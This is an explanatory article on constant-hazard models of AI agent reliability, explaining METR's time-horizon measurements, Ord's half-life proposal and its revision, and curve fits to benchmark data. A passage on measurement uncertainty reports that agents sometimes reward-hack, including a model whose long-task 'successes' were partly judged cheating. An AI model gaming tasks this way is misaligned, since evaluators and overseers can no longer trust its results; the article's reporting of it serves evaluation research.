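# Constant-hazard models of AI agent reliability and achievable task length

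## How task length is measured and what a half-life means

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works through a task in many small steps, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next, until it submits a result. The constant-hazard model is a simple statistical account of how often agents succeed. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a skilled person would need. If so, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and a single number, the half-life, describes each agent.

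The model addresses the problem that agents that handle short tasks reliably often fail at long ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's coding agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The estimates for March were 23% and 13%. Longer tasks may simply give agents more chances to make a mistake. But they may also be harder minute for minute, or include a part the agent cannot do at all, in which case making mistakes less often would help much less.

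### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Much of the evidence on task length comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR publishes the current version on a periodically updated web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The method starts from a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR also wants each task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new fault, is closer to what METR has in mind. This requirement matters for the constant-hazard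 model because a batch of unrelated problems that all had to be solved would show a constant hazard almost by construction. If METR's long tasks were batches of this kind, the hypothesis would be close to trivial.

The first suite had 170 tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks as Time Horizon 1.1 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

METR then contracts professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and times them on the tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and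 a half. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and probably less for somebody who already knows the project. METR uses estimates where it lacks reliable timings, which is the case for most long tasks. It has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

To test an agent, METR puts the model into a scaffold, a program that supplies the tools and manages the loop of action and response, and adjusts the set-up on a small set of practice tasks. It then makes six independent runs at each task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text the model may process. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. Reviewers check runs that show signs of reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by a trick instead of doing the task, and correct the scores where necessary.

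Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, a smooth S-shape that falls from near-certain success to near-certain failure as human time increases. The horizontal axis shows the logarithm of human time, so each doubling takes up the same width, and tasks of a few seconds and tasks of a whole day fit on one chart. The agent's 50% time horizon, or T50, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. T80 is the human time at which it crosses 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original paper, T50 was 59 minutes and T80 was 15 minutes.

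METR prefers the 50% level because it is the easiest to estimate, and higher levels are much harder. In a note METR published nine months after the paper, one of the paper's main authors explains that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so its top and bottom cannot move separately and T80 is not a fully independent measurement. Measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each length band, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's T99 could come out as zero. A constant-hazard model would be most useful at this level, because it allows T99 to be calculated from T50, but nobody can yet check the result against METR's data.

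### What T50 does not measure

A T50 of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. It does not measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that one can safely give the agent any shorter task. According to the same METR note, some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot.

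T50 averages over tasks that differ greatly in difficulty for the agent, even when they take people equally long, so an agent with a two-hour T50 does not have an even chance on each two-hour task. On the first suite, GPT-5 had a T50 of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

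The measured horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by sight than for software tasks. Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about the automation of jobs from the benchmark because its tasks are contrived and its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR concedes a fair part of this. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and its agents did worse on the messier ones.

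For the constant-hazard model, though, unrealistic tasks are a smaller worry than errors in the human times. The model predicts how success falls as tasks get longer, and METR measures task length in human time. Random error in those times makes success seem to fall more gradually than it really does. Difficulty may also rise unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

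### Hazard and half-life

An agent's success curve plots its chance of success against task length. The terms for describing it come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things last before they fail, where the same plot is called a survival curve. The hazard is the rate of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. An adult's hazard of dying rises with age, but a radioactive atom's hazard of decay stays the same however long the atom has lasted, so physicists can describe a whole isotope by its half-life.

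When the hazard is constant, an agent's half-life is its T50. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks. To complete a two-hour task, it has to get through two one-hour stretches, so it succeeds on 25%. Its success rate falls to 6.25% on four-hour tasks and about 0.4% on eight-hour tasks. It succeeds on about 71% of half-hour tasks, because its chance of completing two in a row must be 50%.

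Under a constant hazard, an agent's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how long it has already worked. If an agent with a one-hour half-life has survived the first three hours of a four-hour task, its chance of getting through the last hour is 50%, the same as on a new one-hour task. Ord uses this property to explain why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't extend it to two days by doing a day's work twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both.

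The hazard could instead change during a task. If it fell, an agent with the same one-hour T50 might succeed on 63% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It would do better than the constant-hazard agent on tasks longer than an hour and worse on shorter ones. A rising hazard would have the opposite effect.

METR's pass-or-fail scores record whether a run succeeded but not when it failed, whereas medical researchers usually know when each patient died. Anyone estimating the hazard from METR's data therefore has to infer it by comparing success rates on one-hour tasks with those on different tasks that take two or four hours. Much of the dispute about the model is over whether that inference is sound.

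### Where the idea came from

Engineers know this arithmetic as Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on missile reliability in the mid-twentieth century. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Such a system with 100 parts that each work 99% of the time works about 37% of the time.

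Ord's paper of May 2025 applied this idea to METR's results. If a task is a long series of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt, then the chance of success must decay exponentially with the task's length. The subtasks need not be equally long. In his model, an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is treated as a single piece, as six ten-minute pieces, or as one twenty-minute piece and forty one-minute pieces, because only the total human time matters. Ord judged that exponential curves fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curves, and he took this as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He cautioned that the failure rate was only roughly constant and that it was unknown whether the pattern would hold on other suites of tasks.

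In February 2026 Ord withdrew the claim that the hazard rate is constant and argued instead that it falls. A November 2026 analysis disputes the inference behind that revision.

### Where measured horizons stand

In about three years the T50 of leading agents went from a few minutes to more than a working day.

| Agent | Released | T50 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
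| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | none given here |

The first four rows are METR's values from January 2026. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered recent models' T50 by up to 20%, so the values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high. The value for Opus 4.6 is METR's later figure; METR first reported about 14.5 hours.

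The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite needs tasks that an agent fails as well as tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the results put little upper limit on its horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein, also of METR, insisting that the warnings about extreme noise were serious. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

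Cheating adds to the uncertainty about long tasks. METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how the runs in which the model cheated are scored. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Counting such runs as successes raises the measured success rate on long tasks, so the hazard appears to fall with task length when it may not.

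*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models on 20 November. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

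The growth rate of T50 is more certain than any single horizon. METR's January estimates of its doubling time were 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the March correction, the estimate since 2023 is about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check could not test for one possible bias: stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which could change the trend as well as the horizons.

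Under the constant-hazard model, doubling an agent's T50 means halving its failure rate per minute of human time. Ord noted that in the original data T80 had doubled every 213 days and T50 every 212, as one would expect if progress consisted of halving the hazard about every seven months. This agreement is some evidence for the model, though somewhat weaker than it looks, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve.

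## From the error rate per step to the length of task

The simplest version of the model counts steps instead of minutes. Let p be the chance that the agent gets one step right, called its per-step reliability, and let ε = 1 − p be its error rate. If a single error ruins the task, the agent has to get all n steps right, so its chance of success is pⁿ. This is Lusser's law with steps in place of parts. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time.

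The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state this as Proposition 1. They round the answer up to a whole number because they define the horizon as the first step at which the success rate drops below s. At p = 90% and s = 50%, the formula gives 6.6 steps. The agent has a 53% chance of completing six steps and a 48% chance of completing seven, so its horizon is seven.

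When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and since ln(0.5) is about −0.693, T50 is about 0.693/ε steps. This approximation is about 5% too high at p = 90% and 0.5% too high at p = 99%.

| Per-step reliability | Error rate | T50 in steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 693 | 90% |
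| 99.99% | 0.01% | 6,931 | 99% |

### Proportional cuts in the error rate

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon because it halves the agent's errors. The same half-point increase at 90% removes only one error in twenty, so the horizon grows by about 5%, from 6.6 steps to 6.9. An agent at 90% would have to reach about 95% to double its horizon.

Sinha and colleagues express this as a derivative. For a very small improvement in p, T50 grows by about 0.693/ε² times the improvement, where ε is the error rate per step. Raising p by 0.01 percentage points adds 0.7 steps to T50 when p is 99% and 77 steps when p is 99.9%.

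They also write that the large gains begin above a threshold of accuracy, and they point to sharp growth beyond 80%. The formula has no such threshold. Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% roughly doubles T50, from 3.1 steps to 6.6, just as raising it from 99% to 99.5% does. The curve seems to rise suddenly only because three extra steps are hard to see on an axis that runs into the hundreds.

Since T50 is roughly proportional to 1/ε, it grows hyperbolically as p approaches 100%. If an agent at 99% gained a tenth of a percentage point every month, its T50 would rise from 69 steps to 138 after five months and 693 after nine, and become infinite after ten. METR has observed exponential growth over time, which is slower than hyperbolic growth. Exponential growth requires ε to halve at regular intervals, and each halving adds fewer percentage points to p than the one before. An agent whose T50 starts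 at one step and doubles every period needs a per-step reliability of 50%, then 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that slowing gains on short tests can hide exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. This holds as long as ε keeps halving, but gains in p can also shrink when ε does not keep halving. If ε fell from 1% to a half, a third and then a quarter of a percent, T50 would grow only linearly, from 69 steps to 138, 208 and 277. If ε levelled off at 0.5%, T50 would stop at 138. Slowing gains in accuracy are therefore not enough to tell whether task length is growing exponentially, growing linearly or levelling off.

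### From steps to minutes

A per-step reliability is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the steps. If an agent is 99% reliable over steps that would each take a person one minute, it is 98.01% reliable over two-minute steps, because it has to get two one-minute steps right. Its T50 is 69 minutes in both cases, which is 69 one-minute steps or 34.5 two-minute steps. Two studies that define steps differently can therefore report very different values of p for equally capable agents.

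Making the steps ever shorter gives the continuous version of the model. Let λ be the hazard per minute. If a task of t minutes is divided into n equal steps, the agent has a chance of about λt/n of failing at each step, so it succeeds with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As n grows, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

This form shows why dividing a task into pieces doesn't change the chance of completing it. The chance of completing a 20-minute piece and then a 40-minute piece is e^(−20λ) × e^(−40λ), which equals e^(−60λ), the chance of completing the whole hour. Ord notes that the exponential is the only success curve for which the risk of failing in the next part of a task doesn't depend on how much of it is already done.

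The formula also converts a time horizon into a hazard, since λ = 0.693/T50. Claude Opus 4.6's T50 of 12 hours, or 720 minutes, implies a hazard of just under 0.1% per human minute, and the ends of its confidence interval imply 0.22% and 0.02%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a T50 of about an hour, the hazard was roughly 1.2% per minute. Even with a 12-hour T50, an agent would fail at eight-hour tasks 37% of the time, because the small hazard per minute accumulates over 480 minutes.

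These conversions assume that the number of risky steps rises in proportion to the time a person needs for the task. A person might spend an hour waiting for a program to run, or make five irreversible decisions in a minute. The conversions still work if this variation averages out over a long task, but not if long tasks contain systematically more or fewer risky steps per minute than short ones.

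### Horizons at higher success rates

Ord shows that, under a constant hazard, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(q) times the horizon at success rate q. T80 is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times T50. T99 is about 1/69 of T50, because an agent with a 99% chance of completing each stretch of work has about a 50% chance of completing 69 in a row.

| Horizon | Share of T50 | Length if T50 is 12 hours | Doublings behind T50 | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
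|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 0.32 | 3 h 52 min | 1.6 | 11 months | 7 months |
| T90 | 0.15 | 1 h 49 min | 2.7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| T99 | 0.0145 | 10 minutes | 6.1 | 43 months | 24 months |
| T99.9 | 0.0014 | 1 minute | 9.4 | 66 months | 38 months |

For T99 to reach today's T50, every horizon has to grow 69-fold, which takes 6.1 doublings. That is 43 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, or 24 months if the doubling time is four months, which is close to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years at the slower pace and 13 months at the faster one.

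There is little data to check these ratios against. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts a T80 of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, but a falling hazard would also make T80 shorter than predicted. In his February 2026 revision, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he called the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" and warned that T99 is probably shorter than the constant-hazard model implies. If so, the true delays are longer than those in the table.

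A constant hazard also keeps the delays fixed as agents improve, because halving it doubles every horizon, including T50, T80 and T99. This relation does not hold for hazards of every shape, although Ord claimed in 2025 that it does. If the hazard falls during a task, halving it at every moment more than doubles T50, because more runs reach the later, safer part of the work. All horizons grow by the same factor whenever the success curve stretches horizontally without otherwise changing shape, and curves of many shapes can stretch this way. The nearly equal doubling times of T50 and T80 are therefore consistent with a constant hazard, but also with other hazard shapes.

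### The assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes that the task needs every step, errors are independent, the error rate stays constant, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues assume constant, independent step accuracy and no self-correction only for this calculation. In their experiments, they found that accuracy per step changes as a task goes on.

Tasks often include steps that can fail without changing the result. An agent can spend ten minutes on a pointless search and still submit the right answer, or find a second route after the first one fails. The n in the formula should therefore count only the steps that can make the task fail, which may be far fewer than the steps the agent takes.

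If errors are not independent, the average error rate does not determine the success rate. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong over many 100-step tasks. If the errors are scattered at random, 37% of runs contain no error. If they come in bursts of ten, there is only one burst for every ten runs, and about 90% of runs contain no error. The formula pⁿ depends on the rate of *first* errors, because the first error ruins the run. Any tendency for one mistake to lead a language model into more therefore makes no difference to success under pⁿ, though people sometimes raise it as an objection.

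Variation in the error rate matters most when a few steps are much harder than the rest. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of success on each of 50 steps and a 60% chance on one other, it completes the task 57% of the time, and the hard step accounts for nearly all of its failures. Adding 50 more easy steps lowers the success rate only to 54%, whereas a constant-hazard model would predict 33% for a task twice as long.

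Repair affects how often errors lead to failure more than anything else does, because an agent that catches most of its mistakes can make many and still finish the task.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had already used the same formula in 2023 to reach a far more pessimistic conclusion about autoregressive language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each choice on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) considered the probability ε that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with length. He declared such models "doomed" and said the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. He repeated the claim at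 New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates a half-life of about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token and about 700 at 0.1%. A model would need an error rate of no more than about seven in a million to have an even chance of getting through 100,000 tokens without an error.

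LeCun accepts that training can lower ε. In posts reproduced by *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, he argued that training cannot eliminate the problem. But a finite task only requires ε to be low enough, since under the formula the probability of success approaches zero only as length grows without limit. Sinha and colleagues read the same equation optimistically, because each halving of ε doubles the achievable length. On the constant-hazard model, the rise in T50 from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 implies a 200-fold cut in the hazard in about three years. LeCun's argument has done badly as a forecast that autoregressive models would stay confined to short tasks.

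The argument also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that the set of possible prompts is too vast to cover. That may well be true, and it would explain why a model fails on unusual prompts, but it doesn't show that a model can't recover from a mistake halfway through an answer.

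In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) gave a Llama 3 model an opening sentence that called Mark Zuckerberg the CEO of Apple. The model went on to correct the mistake and name Facebook, but in other attempts it continued with the false premise. A few prompts are not enough to establish how often models correct themselves, but they show that a wrong token doesn't always make the rest of the output wrong. Sawtell-Rickson adds that LeCun's preferred alternative, a system that plans by predicting how the world will change, would also accumulate prediction errors.

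The meaning of (1 − ε)ⁿ depends on what counts as an error. If ε includes errors that the model later corrects, the formula gives the chance of writing a text with no errors at all, which is a much stricter standard than a correct answer. It gives the chance of a correct answer if ε includes only errors from which the answer never recovers, but then there is no obvious reason why the risk should be the same at every token.

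The exponential decline depends on the error rate being constant. In general, the chance of staying on track for n tokens is the product (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ), where each ε is the risk at that token given no fatal error so far. This is true by definition, whether or not errors are independent. If every risk stays above some fixed positive level, the product falls at least exponentially, but if the risks shrink fast enough, it levels off above zero. For example, with a risk of 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, even an endless text would have a 98% chance of staying correct. LeCun's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk per token stays above some fixed positive level, which the algebra can't establish.

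Miranda proposes an experiment to test this but reports no results. Using language models paired with a strict checker, such as the software that verifies proofs in the Lean language, he would compare the constant-error formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. He argues that if the two-state model fits better, the useful contrast is between systems with and without a checker, and there is no reason to abandon autoregressive models.

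### Errors at a few decisive points

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, and n − k others, which grammar and the nearby words largely determine. Factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic are examples of key tokens. The chance of a correct text is then roughly

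(1 − ε_key)ᵏ × (1 − ε_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where ε_key is the error rate on key tokens and ε_non the much lower rate on the rest. They propose that ε_non approaches zero as context accumulates, in which case success depends almost entirely on k.

How fast success falls then depends on how k grows with length. Suppose a model gets 1,000-token texts right 80% of the time, makes errors only on key tokens, and now has to write 4,000 tokens:

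| Growth of key tokens with length | Success at 4,000 tokens | Form of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 41% | Exponential |
| With the square root of length | 64% | Stretched exponential |
| With the logarithm of length | 77% | Power law |
| No further growth | 80% | None |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the three slower declines, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They cite Fang and colleagues' measurement that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, k still grows in proportion to n, and the decline remains exponential with a half-life about eleven times as long. The decline takes a slower form only if the share of key tokens falls as texts grow longer.

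Arbuzov and colleagues also point to a method that discards 99% of a model's context with an accuracy loss below 1.5%, and infer that the number of key tokens must have a ceiling on such tasks. The method shows that a model can work from very little of what it has read, but not how many of the tokens it writes could ruin the answer. A wrong digit in a line of otherwise predictable code can be fatal. The error rate on the other tokens also has to keep falling. If it stayed at one in 100,000, those tokens alone would cause an exponential decline, with a half-life of about 69,000 tokens. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argue for their curves from supporting evidence instead of fitting them to data.

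Ord's model can hold despite most of these objections because it measures task length in human minutes. An agent may make and fix dozens of errors in an hour of work, but only the errors it never fixes count towards the hazard. If those occur at a constant rate per human minute, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, even if the risk is spread unevenly across tokens. Debugging a complicated system could produce a constant rate, because decisive points keep arising throughout the work. A project that depends on one early design choice, followed by hours of routine work, would have a high hazard at the start and a low one afterwards.

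## Curves fitted to benchmark results

Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. METR's tasks take people from about a second to more than 20 hours, a range wide enough to test this prediction.

### Ord's exponential curves

Ord made the first check in 2025, by eye. METR had plotted six agents' success rates against task length and fitted a curve to each agent's results. Ord drew an exponential curve over each plot. His curves were closer to the data than METR's for some agents and further away for others, and he judged that the two kinds fitted about equally well overall. He preferred the exponential because it has only one adjustable number, the agent's half-life, while METR's curve has two. Other things being equal, a curve with fewer adjustable numbers is less likely to match the data by luck. Ord didn't calculate how well either curve fitted, and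 he left a formal comparison for future work.

A handful of long tasks could have decided the comparison either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task of two to four hours, but according to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, there were only six, mostly from cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that the model failed because of the subject, since AI companies were wary of cyber skills in early 2025. Length alone could also explain the failures. With a T50 of 59 minutes, the exponential predicts 12% success on three-hour tasks, so an agent that matched it would fail all six about 46% of the time, at one run per task. METR's curve predicts about 25% success, and an agent that matched it would still fail all six 18% of the time.

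People's results departed from the model more clearly. METR's human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but their success rate was above 20%. Ord thought that people might be better than agents at repairing a subtask that had gone wrong. Another possible explanation he gave was that the chart pooled people of different ability. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the stronger people, so the pooled curve falls more slowly than an exponential, even if each person's hazard is constant.

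### Curves with an adjustable shape

An exponential curve can't show whether the hazard rises or falls, because it has no parameter for shape. The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the scale, and κ sets the shape. In terms of T50, the same curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

When κ = 1, the curve is exponential and the hazard is constant. The hazard falls with task length if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. If a task is twice as long, the success rate is the original rate to the power 2^κ. At κ = 0.6 that power is about 1.5, so an agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks completes 71% of two-hour tasks, compared with 64% under a constant hazard. These fits combine results from many tasks, so κ describes the shape of the curve for the pooled tasks.

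METR's own curve is log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

The slope β measures how sharply success falls with task length. Each doubling of length divides the odds of success by 2^β. At β = 1, an agent with odds of four to one on one-hour tasks (80%) has odds of two to one on two-hour tasks (67%) and even odds on four-hour tasks (50%). METR uses the curve to describe how success varies with length and doesn't present it as an account of what happens during a run, but reading it as a survival curve usually gives a falling hazard. The hazard at length t is β × (1 − S(t)) / t, which falls from the start if β is 1 or less and rises for a while before falling if β is above 1.

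The ratio of T80 to T50 also determines each curve's shape parameter. The ratio is 4^(−1/β) for the log-logistic and 0.32^(1/κ) for the Weibull. METR measured a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but the measured ratio corresponds to β = 1 or κ = 0.82, so it could equally reflect a gently falling hazard.

METR's later data look less exponential than the data Ord used. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1.22 has the same ratio of T80 to T50 as an exponential curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's results and found slopes above 1 for 15 of 32 models on the original suite, but for only one of 20 on the expanded suite. GPT-5's slope fell from 1.11 to 0.79. Since the model was the same, the change must have come from the tasks, their human times or the way METR ran them.

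### Hamilton's refit and Ord's revision

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull and log-logistic curves to METR's data, and repeated the analysis in early February with the expanded suite. As Zhao reports, κ was about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. It was below 1 for every language model. More capable models had a lower hazard at every length, but κ was not clearly linked to capability. The Weibull fitted better for seven language models and the log-logistic for another seven, so the data didn't favour either curve.

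These results changed Ord's mind, and on 4 February he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. He didn't rely on the Weibull's closer fit, because the Weibull includes the exponential as a special case and so can never fit worse. On this account, progress had come from reducing the hazard by the same factor at all task lengths, while its shape hardly changed.

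All the models attempted largely the same tasks with the same recorded human times, so if some tasks are broken or mistimed, every model's κ will shift in the same direction. Finding κ below 1 for fourteen models is therefore weaker evidence of a falling hazard than fourteen independent results would be.

The size of the departure from a constant hazard is also unclear. Ord describes the models' κ values as clustered around 0.6, the bottom of the range that Zhao gives. A constant hazard predicts 6% success on tasks four times as long as T50. With κ = 0.9 the prediction is 9%, a difference that would hardly matter in practice, but with κ = 0.6 it is 20%.

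Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a lower κ than other agents, closer to the human value, because its T50 was excellent but its T80 was only average. Instead, its κ was similar to that of other agents, and its scale parameter was similar to that of humans. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise. A mistake in METR's fitting procedure may also have contributed. Until March, the procedure penalised steep curves, which raised T50 for strong agents and lowered T80 for nearly all agents, exaggerating the gap between T50 and T80 that Ord was trying to explain.

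A Weibull curve can describe people's results on long tasks well and still be absurd for short ones, because the same shape parameter has to fit both. With the human shape parameter of 0.37 and a T50 of an hour and a half, the curve predicts 22% success on 12-hour tasks, in line with what METR observed. The same curve puts the human T99 at 0.06 seconds, which would mean that skilled professionals fail more than 1% of the time on any task longer than that.

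### METR's comparison of curves

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR published a broader comparison of about a dozen ways to draw a success curve, including the Weibull, several versions of the log-logistic, and methods that follow the data without assuming a formula. He removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the results on the missing family. He removed whole families because a curve could otherwise do well just by being fitted to near-copies of the tasks it had to predict.

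A log-logistic curve with the same slope for every agent made the best predictions. METR's standard version, which gives each agent its own slope, did slightly worse, as did the Weibull. There is apparently too little data to estimate a separate shape for each agent, so doing so adds more noise than information.

This test is consistent with half of Ord's original proposal, that one number per agent is enough, provided that all agents share a curve shape. Barry didn't include the plain exponential among his candidates, so the test doesn't show whether the shared shape is exponential. But his horizons for Opus 4.6 under the shared slope imply a β of about 0.84, well below the 1.22 that would approximate a constant hazard.

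For Opus 4.6, the choice among reasonable curves changed T50 by a factor of about 1.5 and T80 by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a lower T50 and a higher T80 than METR's standard fit. With the shared slope, for instance, T50 was about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Other agents' horizons generally changed less.

Nguyen and Fithian later improved on the shared-slope curve by bending it to follow the nearly flat stretch in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. The bent curve predicted better on all 12 of their measures, with most of the gain coming from agents with a T50 of 2 to 15 minutes. Success hardly drops across the flat stretch. Fitting a Weibull curve to this pattern would give a falling hazard, but METR's 30-minute tasks may just not be much harder for agents than its 2-minute ones. For the strongest agents, the bent curve nearly coincides with the simple one, so the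 flat stretch can't explain a low κ there.

### What else can flatten a curve

Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on the fit. METR's procedure chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. If a curve predicts 99.9% success on a task, a failure there counts about ten times as heavily against the curve as a failure on a task with even odds. These failures therefore make the fitted curve shallower along its whole length. As METR explains, this raises T50 and lowers T80, and the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

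Barry measured the effect by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Although this strictly improved the agent's record, its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, while its T80 nearly doubled to more than two hours.

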